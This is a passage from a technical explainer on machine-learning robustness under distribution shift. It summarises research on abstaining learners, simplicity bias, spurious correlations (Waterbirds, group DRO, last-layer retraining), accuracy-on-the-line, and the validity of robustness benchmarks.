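Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee few errors on Q and few refusals on P, for any P and Q. With a VC dimension (V) of 10 and a million each of labelled and unlabelled examples (n), their formula limits errors to 6.8 per cent of cases from Q and refusals to 3.4 per cent of cases from P. These limits shrink roughly with √(V/n), much more slowly than the V/n rate that applies when training and test data come from the same distribution. They prove that for some classes no method can do better.

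The guarantees cannot limit refusals on Q, because the algorithm may refuse every new case if P and Q have no inputs in common. Noise also weakens the guarantees. If the best rule is wrong 1 per cent of the time on both distributions, no method can push errors and refusals below the order of √0.01, or 10 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against the method where refusals would fall mostly on one group of people, as they might with a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more varied data instead, even if it costs more.

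### Testing the new data first

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner refuse the whole batch of new cases instead of individual ones. If it accepts the batch, its error on those cases must be small. It must also accept, with high probability, when the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, because otherwise it could meet the error requirement by refusing every batch.

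One of their tests compares the training inputs with the new inputs on the averages of the features and of products of up to k features. If the averages match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the new ones. The test can reject a batch of new inputs because of a harmless shift.

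A more selective test exists for half-spaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. When the cut-off is zero, the training data narrow the true rule to a small range of candidates, and the learner checks how many new cases fall where those candidates disagree. A large shift in the inputs passes the test if few new cases fall in that region.

Neither test can detect a change in the labels alone. If psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis but the patients stay the same, the inputs still match, so the learner has to accept. When no rule fits both distributions perfectly, the guaranteed error therefore includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid this term.

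Work from 2026 has mostly made such learners faster. The algorithm in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly looks for regions that hold far more of the new cases than of the training cases, taking the model's predictions into account, and withholds predictions there. For rules such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)", with s bracketed terms and evenly distributed yes-or-no inputs, this reduces the growth of the exponent in the running time from roughly √s to the square of log s. The error guarantee still contains λ, split into a source part and a target part. If the learner may refuse up to 10 per cent of cases like those in training, every percentage point in the source part adds ten percentage points to the error bound.

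These speeds require the training inputs to have a simple known distribution, such as a Gaussian, which hospital images do not have. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that an assumption of this kind is probably unavoidable. Without one, refusing whole batches is computationally as hard as refusing single cases, and a fast method for half-spaces would also solve a problem that has been open for decades. They also show that if the learner can request labels for inputs of its own choosing before it sees any new cases, it can learn half-spaces efficiently with abstention, whatever the distributions of the training and new inputs.

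## Why do models rely on spurious features when better ones are in the data?

If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model can classify all of them correctly by either build or background, and its inductive bias determines which it uses. Models can also fail when the data favour build. Suppose that build identifies every animal correctly, but one animal in twenty stands on the other species' usual ground. Classifying by background then gets 5 per cent of the training photographs wrong. Empirical risk minimization should therefore select build, but neural networks trained on data like these often still rely on the background.

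In the ice-cream example there was no better rule to find, because the shop had recorded only clothing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structural failure" for cases where the most accurate model on matched data has to use a spurious feature. Its example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the marks carried extra information about the diagnosis. But when doctors use the network to help them reach a judgement, they have not yet drawn any marks.

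### Simplicity bias

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. This procedure tends to find simple solutions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Several researchers had credited this bias with the good performance of large networks on matched data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm.

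They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. If one class always has positive values and the other negative values, a single cut-off is enough. In what they call a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so the boundary needs four cut-offs.

Shah and colleagues trained neural networks on datasets with one simple feature and many more complex "5-slab" features. Each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself. After training, they shuffled the values of some features among the test cases so that those features no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the 5-slab features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 per cent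 accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

Four standard image networks learned from images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. A zero always appeared with a car, and a one with a truck. All four networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

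The simple and complex features in these experiments were equally predictive, but Shah and colleagues also tested a case in which the complex features were better. The simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95 per cent of the time, while each 7-slab feature predicted it perfectly. Small networks still relied on the simple feature, and their accuracy on test data from the same distribution was about 95 per cent. A wide search over training settings did not raise it. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even without distribution shift.

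They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. One of the data's d features was linear, one was a 3-slab feature and the rest were noise. Training made the weights on the linear feature roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, and the 3-slab weights hardly moved from their starting values. A rough explanation is that the first training steps change a weight in proportion to the average of label times feature, with the labels coded as +1 and −1. This average is zero for a symmetric 3-slab feature because one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides.

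Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined simplicity bias more generally and established it for networks of this type. It is less certain how much this bias explains the problems models have with real data. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the tendency of spurious features to be simple is a hypothesis, although it is plausible for the colour of the ground. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can disadvantage one group even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, merely because that group's cases are more complex for the model.

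### How gradient descent keeps a feature it does not need

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks where simplicity bias cannot explain why models use spurious features. In these tasks, a linear boundary on the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature predicts it correctly only most of the time. Linear classifiers still relied on the spurious feature, and Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two properties of the training data, which they call statistical and geometric skews.

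A toy dataset shows the statistical skew. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The build feature always equals y. The ground feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it equals y for a share p of the animals, here 0.9. The classifier computes a × build + b × ground and predicts a cow if the sum is positive. It doesn't need b at all. With an exponential loss, which is small when the sum is large and has the right sign, the average training loss is

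L = p e^−(a+b) + (1 − p) e^−(a−b)

Both weights start at zero, where every animal has the same loss. The first step therefore follows the majority and raises b by 2p − 1, or 0.8, for every 1 it adds to a. If the steps are very small, the weights after training time t are

a = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

b = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The weight on the ground rises towards ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.10, and levels off. The weight on build keeps growing, but only logarithmically, so the ratio b/a falls slowly, from 0.46 at t = 10 to 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Animals on the wrong ground push b down, but less and less as their loss shrinks. If p is one half, b stays at zero. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the same slow decay, at a rate of 1/ln t, occurs in all easy tasks without geometric skew, and that a stronger spurious correlation makes it slower.

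The leftover weight is harmless as long as the ground feature keeps its two values, because a is larger than b. It can cause errors if the feature becomes more extreme than it was in training. At t = 1,000, the model classifies a cow as a camel once the ground value falls below −5.8.

To look for this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the images in the first copy until they outnumbered those in the second by ten to one. The duplicates added no new information about where the classes lie, but networks trained with them relied more on the spurious feature. This happened with both handwritten digits and photographs.

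The geometric skew affects even a linear classifier that has trained for an unlimited time. Such a classifier approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training cases. For the toy data, that boundary uses build alone. Real cows vary, though, so suppose that a few odd-looking cows have a build score of only 0.2, and that all of them stand on grass because an odd-looking cow on sand would be doubly rare. Suppose the reverse is true of camels, so that the few odd-looking ones all stand on sand.

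The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights for which y times the sum is at least 1 in every training case. With build alone, a must be 5, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. With both features, a = 1.67 and b = 0.67 satisfy the condition. An odd-looking cow on grass then scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1, and an ordinary cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. The size of the weights, √(a² + b²), is 1.8 instead of 5, so the max-margin classifier uses the ground as well as build. If an odd-looking cow later appears on sand, it scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier labels it a camel.

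The majority group generally contains more of the hard cases, and the spurious feature lets a model classify them with smaller weights. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the weight a model gives to a spurious feature with values ±1. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority cases with invariant features, divided by the size needed for all cases. The spurious weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As the minority shrinks, r falls towards 0 and the lower bound rises towards 1. If the minority is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the spurious weight cannot be positive. They also show that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks when both skews are absent.

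Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, found that spurious correlations were less of a problem for small neural networks on easy tasks. On data in four well-separated clusters, ERM remained accurate until about 99 per cent of the training examples carried the correlation. The test cases came from the same four clusters, where a small remaining weight on the spurious feature would rarely change a prediction. On harder tasks, larger networks relied less on the spurious feature when the invariant one required a complicated boundary, but more when counterexamples were scarce and the clusters overlapped, so that no rule could be perfect.

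### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 is underspecified because it has many solutions. Which predictor the pipeline returns may depend on details that nobody chose for their effect on the result, such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

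This suggests a way to tell an underspecified failure from a structural one. Networks trained in the same way should all have the same defect if accuracy on matched data requires a spurious feature, but they should differ if the pipeline is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained copies of a model that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, checked that their ordinary test scores were equal, and put them through stress tests. These tests compared accuracy across subgroups, used shifted data, or checked whether a prediction changed after an edit that should make no difference. The copies diverged in every area examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

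Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, consistently used the simple feature. The two findings are compatible, because an inductive bias can consistently decide between equally predictive features in some cases and leave the choice to chance in others. Deliberate training choices also affect which features a network learns. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that large gradient steps favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

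Underspecification also means a predictor that uses the right features may already be among those with the best matched score, so steering training towards it need not lower that score.

### Waterbirds

The best-known test of these ideas is Waterbirds, a dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another. The training set has 4,795 images in four groups.

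| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four group sizes but swaps waterbirds with landbirds and water with land, so it gives 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.

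Classifying by background alone gives the right answer for 95 per cent of the training images. Researchers compare a model's average accuracy with its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM and got an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent. The average stays high because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of the data, so misclassifying 40 per cent of them lowers it by about half a percentage point.

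The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it fitted these counterexamples in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If group g has n_g training examples, the objective is

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

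where θ stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over the examples in group g. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. It needs to know each training image's group, but nobody has to supply the group when the model is in use.

The group DRO objective alone is not enough for a large network. Once the network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the worst group no longer stands out. Group DRO therefore worked well only when the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large weights.

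| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, best settings found | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Under the strong penalty the network could no longer fit everything, and ERM fit the smallest group poorly because that raised the average loss the least. The best settings for group DRO also included a correction for group size. The researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C was chosen by experiment. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, which compensates for the greater risk of memorising a small group.

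A simpler method is to sample all groups equally often, which is a form of importance weighting. It reached 88.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, but it did less well on MultiNLI, which Sagawa and colleagues also tested. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction. Equal sampling reached only 64.8 per cent on the worst group, compared with 66.4 for ERM and 77.7 for group DRO.

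### Retraining only the last layer

In an image network of this kind, most of the layers turn the picture into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these to produce a prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM, froze the features, and replaced the last layer with a new one fitted to a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above group DRO's 91.4, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent.

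This can work only if the network has learned features of the birds. In a more direct test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test images but 94.0 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey did only slightly better, at 95.5 per cent.

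These networks had previously been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, so they may have learned about birds from it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without such pretraining, on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit in the top half always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half accurately when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, this worked well only when the correlation with the top half was 99 per cent or lower. So a network's internal layers can represent a feature that its predictions don't use.

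The failure in such cases is largely due to the weights of the last layer. In the toy dataset, balancing the data means setting p to one half, which keeps the weight on the ground feature at zero. Refitting the last layer on balanced data still requires information that the original training did not use. When every training bird is on its usual background, only the balanced images show that the bird determines the label. Even when the training set contained counterexamples, reusing it to fit the last layer worked less well than using new images, probably because the network had already fitted those examples.

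Last-layer retraining has limits. On MultiNLI it raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent, but group DRO scored higher. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried it on an ImageNet network that tended to classify objects by their texture. In images where shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on images without reliable texture raised that share to 81.4 per cent.

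### Finding shortcuts in text classifiers

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to name the spurious feature and label examples of it. *UNMASK* automates this for text. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, each written as a short program that returns true or false. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.

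A correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it, so the researchers next test this with an intervention. They have a language model edit each text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, then measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept the correct label.

The filter selected ten patterns from MultiNLI. Tests on two widely used language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, yet neither network relied on it. In film reviews, the filter found words strongly correlated with the verdict, but none of the 13 patterns that could be tested had a significant effect on predictions. This is only limited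 evidence that the networks ignored those patterns, because an edit that keeps a review favourable has to leave other signs of approval in the text, so the prediction should not change much.

The confirmed patterns can then define the groups for last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1 per cent with groups labelled by hand. RoBERTa improved from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent.

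On sentence pairs, however, retraining BERT's last layer lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by 3.4 percentage points and did not make the model more robust. *UNMASK* attributes this to grammatical patterns that are spread across all three labels, which a new last layer on frozen features cannot reweight. Training BERT alongside a second model that used only the shortcuts, so that BERT gained less from learning them, worked best. On HANS, a test set for shortcuts such as word overlap between the sentences, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent. RoBERTa started at 74.5 per cent and gained about four points.

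The results on sentence pairs also show signs of underspecification. With another of the training methods, the scores of three BERT runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points on ordinary MultiNLI data and 2.87 on HANS.

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and larger language models may rely on different shortcuts. The intervention's edits also often remove several patterns at once, in which case the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. The search would miss shortcuts based on topic or writing style, because a short true-or-false program cannot express them.

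## How well does accuracy on matched data predict accuracy on shifted data?

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on matched data, because they rarely have labelled examples from every setting where a model will be used. On Waterbirds, this practice would have favoured ERM over the best version of group DRO, even though ERM was much less accurate on the worst group. Across many other shifts, however, researchers have found that the models with the best accuracy on matched data also do best on shifted data.

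### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to the leading image networks of the time. They tested each model on matched and shifted data and plotted its two accuracies as a single point.

For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line when both accuracies were plotted on the probit scale. This scale converts each accuracy to the value below which that share of a standard Gaussian distribution lies. It stretches differences near 100 per cent, so that going from 95 to 99 per cent covers about the same distance as going from 80 to 94. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

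| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
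| Wildlife photographs, no pretraining | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Models generally lost accuracy on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or cutting the training set to 1 per cent of its original size moved the model along the line relating the two accuracies. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not imply this pattern, since it only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be.

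The relation between matched and shifted accuracy already had exceptions in 2021. Miller and colleagues list the case with an R² of 0.536 among their precise trends, but that fit is loose. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue samples, models with 95 per cent accuracy on matched data scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (no better than guessing) to 95 per cent on samples from a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

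Pretraining sometimes changed the relation. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the common line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These networks were still less accurate on the new test set than on the old one, but the gap was smaller than usual. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from fitting the CIFAR-10 training data and partly from harder test images.

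### A Gaussian explanation

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the d features follow a Gaussian distribution centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, its matched accuracy satisfies

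Φ⁻¹(acc_matched) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The left-hand side is the accuracy on the probit scale. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with γσ. Substituting these into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_matched) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ/‖θ‖

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is small, of order 1/√d. Dropping it leaves a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, matched accuracies of 80, 95 and 99 per cent correspond to shifted accuracies of 72, 88 and 95 per cent.

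The model also explains one of the exceptions, because it predicts that the linear relationship can fail if the shift changes the relative spread of the data in different directions. Adding equal noise to every pixel does this, and R² was only 0.44 for CIFAR-10 images with such noise. It rose to 0.93 when the researchers added noise with the same pattern of variation as the images.

### Shifts that break a spurious correlation

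The derivation holds only if Δ is independent of the classifier. A spurious correlation that reverses violates this condition, because training has put weight on the feature whose correlation with the label changes.

An invented example with cows (+1) and camels (−1) shows the effect. In the training data, each animal's build score and ground score both average +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The classifiers predict the sign of build + b × ground and differ only in b. The shift changes only how strongly the ground score correlates with the animal.

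| Weight on ground (b) | Matched accuracy (%) | Correlation halved (%) | Correlation gone (%) | Correlation reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 87 | 81 | 67 |
| 1 | 92 | 86 | 76 | 50 |

If the correlation is only half as strong after the shift, the classifiers that use the ground still do better than the one that ignores it, so a developer who tested them on such data would see no harm in the spurious feature. If the correlation vanishes or reverses, the classifier with the best matched accuracy has the worst shifted accuracy. Real models also differ in how well they measure build, and measuring it better raises both accuracies. The overall trend therefore depends on whether these differences are larger than the differences in how much models rely on the ground.

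*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a general condition for a reliable test: the shifted data must either reverse the non-causal correlations or make them weak enough relative to the noise. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, the linear relationship between matched and shifted accuracy disappears. They find that most leading benchmarks still show this relationship, and conclude that these benchmarks are probably unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

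In the satellite image dataset, for example, *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, notes that the mix of labels differs between African and other regions. But the test images come from later years and do not reverse the correlation between region and label. To build better tests, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that act as natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

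The audit undermines a common reading of the line, that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. It doesn't show that they often matter, because it covers benchmarks and not the conditions that deployed models meet. There is at least one example of an inverse relation between matched and shifted accuracy in chest X-rays, though it is partly artificial because Zech and colleagues made pneumonia rates unequal at the two training hospitals.

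A positive correlation between matched and shifted accuracy can also hide a negative correlation within part of the shifted data. Suppose that model B has higher matched accuracy than model A. On three-fifths of the shifted cases, B gets 65 per cent right and A gets 70, but on the rest B gets 90 per cent right and A gets 60. B's overall shifted accuracy is higher, at 75 per cent against 66, although B is worse on most of the cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that searches shifted test sets for such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, it found subsets on which higher matched accuracy predicted lower shifted accuracy, some of them containing more than half of the test set. A search like this can find small subsets by chance, so the size of the subsets is stronger evidence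 than their existence. The paper also reports that the subsets are semantically coherent, which random collections of hard cases would not be.

### Noisy labels and the wrong line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples can help to reverse the relation between accuracy on matched data and accuracy on shifted data. Large networks often interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. If someone has labelled a cow as a camel, a network cannot fit that label using the animal's build. It has to use irrelevant details of the photograph, such as a fence post or the shape of a cloud, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features.

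Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features, and a shift that changes only such features. It requires three conditions:

- The weights on those k features all have sizes between τ and M.
- On average, the shift pushes against the weights, lowering the score by at least γ for each unit of total weight.
- No case that the classifier labels positive has a score above C, where C is at most τγk.

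The shift then lowers a positive score by at least τγk on average, which is enough to cancel it. The random part of the shift, with spread σ in each feature, matters less as k grows. The probability that the classifier changes its answer for a positive case is at least

1 − exp[−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)]

If τ, M and σ are all 1, γ is 0.25 and C is 15, this comes to 39 per cent with 100 nuisance features and 95 per cent with 200.

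When some labels are wrong, more training data can lower accuracy on shifted data. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set contains more of them, and the classifier needs more nuisance features to fit them. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20 per cent of the labels flipped. Larger training sets raised accuracy on matched data but lowered it on shifted data. With clean labels, both rose.

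The simulated shift is harsher than most real ones, because the researchers calculated it from each trained classifier's weights to oppose them. As they turned the shift towards a right angle with the weights, accuracy on matched data and accuracy on shifted data began to rise together again. Outside a simulation, something else has to align one shift with the weights of many models. A spurious feature can do this, because models trained on the same data tend to use it in the same way.

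Experiments with images are consistent with this. In the first, networks classified handwritten digits by whether they were below 5. The researchers correlated the digit's colour with its label in 35 per cent of one set of training images and 70 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of the shifted test images. They trained networks between 16 and 2,048 units wide until each fitted every training label. When few labels were wrong, the networks with higher matched accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy, but when more labels were wrong, those with higher matched accuracy had lower shifted accuracy.

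The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90 per cent of the training images, each kind of site was paired with a fixed region of the world, and each label had a 50 per cent chance of being corrupted. Among roughly 400 networks, those that fitted all the noisy labels showed a negative relation between matched and shifted accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels because of early stopping, small size or a penalty on large weights. With noisy labels but no pairing of site and region, there was almost no relation.

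The negative relation in the satellite images appeared only when wrong labels, a perfect fit and a spurious correlation occurred together. But corrupting half the labels is extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues show these relations only in scatter plots, without correlation coefficients. The positive relation with clean labels is consistent with the audit of benchmarks. The shifted images were the dataset's ordinary test images from later years, so the design did not reverse the pairing.

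### From one shifted test set to another

A developer might respond by adding a shifted test set to the evaluation. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one such test set predicts success on others. They used seven language models from two families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on a few dozen to 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset of sentence pairs, then tested it on the other dataset and six further test sets, including HANS and PAWS. In PAWS, the two sentences share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

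After training on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model scored 96.1 per cent on new SNLI pairs. On shifted data, it scored 86.0 per cent on MultiNLI but only 49.7 per cent on PAWS, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Someone who tested it only on MultiNLI would have concluded that it handled shifted data well.

Such failures were common. Fine-tuning the seven models on each of the two datasets produced 14 fine-tuned models, and 11 of these scored at least 70 per cent on the other dataset. On the remaining six test sets, those 11 scored below 55 per cent in 29 of 66 cases. Which model did better also depended on the test set. When both were trained on SNLI, the largest OPT model beat the largest OLMo2 model by 16 percentage points on SciTail, a set of science questions, but lost to it by 20 on PAWS.

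Comparing raw scores across test sets can exaggerate how closely they are related, because a model that improves at the task in general tends to improve on all of them. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect with partial correlations. They measured a model's scores at several points during fine-tuning and, for each shifted test set j, fitted a curve f_j that predicts the shifted score from the matched score. The residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

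e_j = shifted score on j − f_j(matched score)

If a model scores 59 per cent on HANS when the curve predicts 56, its residual is +3. The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between their residuals. It is positive if the model tends to exceed its predicted accuracy on both sets at the same points in training, and negative if it tends to exceed it on one while falling short on the other.

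The partial correlations followed no general pattern. The correlation between two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and correlations did not become stronger in larger models. Some of the variation may be noise, since each model had only three training runs and scores from neighbouring points in a run are not independent. Boglioni and colleagues also studied only one kind of task and could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data during pretraining. But the PAWS scores do not depend on the partial correlations, and they are enough to show that a good score on one shifted test set can mislead.

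### Benchmarks that disagree on the best method

Researchers also use benchmarks to compare methods for reducing reliance on spurious features. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that these benchmarks often rank methods differently. In published results for 22 methods, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated. In Bell and colleagues' own evaluation, a different method came first on Waterbirds.

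They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- *ERM failure*: a model trained by ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks that test the same thing, and differently from those that do not.

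To apply the third criterion, they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model by ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model)]

A high K means that discouraging use of the spurious feature helps a lot. A K near zero means that the worst group is either not difficult or difficult for other reasons. Convergent validity is the rate at which a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows.

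| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG (photograph backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three criteria, and MultiNLI fails the third. MultiNLI's failure may explain why sampling all groups equally helped on Waterbirds but not on MultiNLI. If the spurious correlation is not the main difficulty in MultiNLI, removing it would help little. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which may similarly explain why its results differ from those on Waterbirds.

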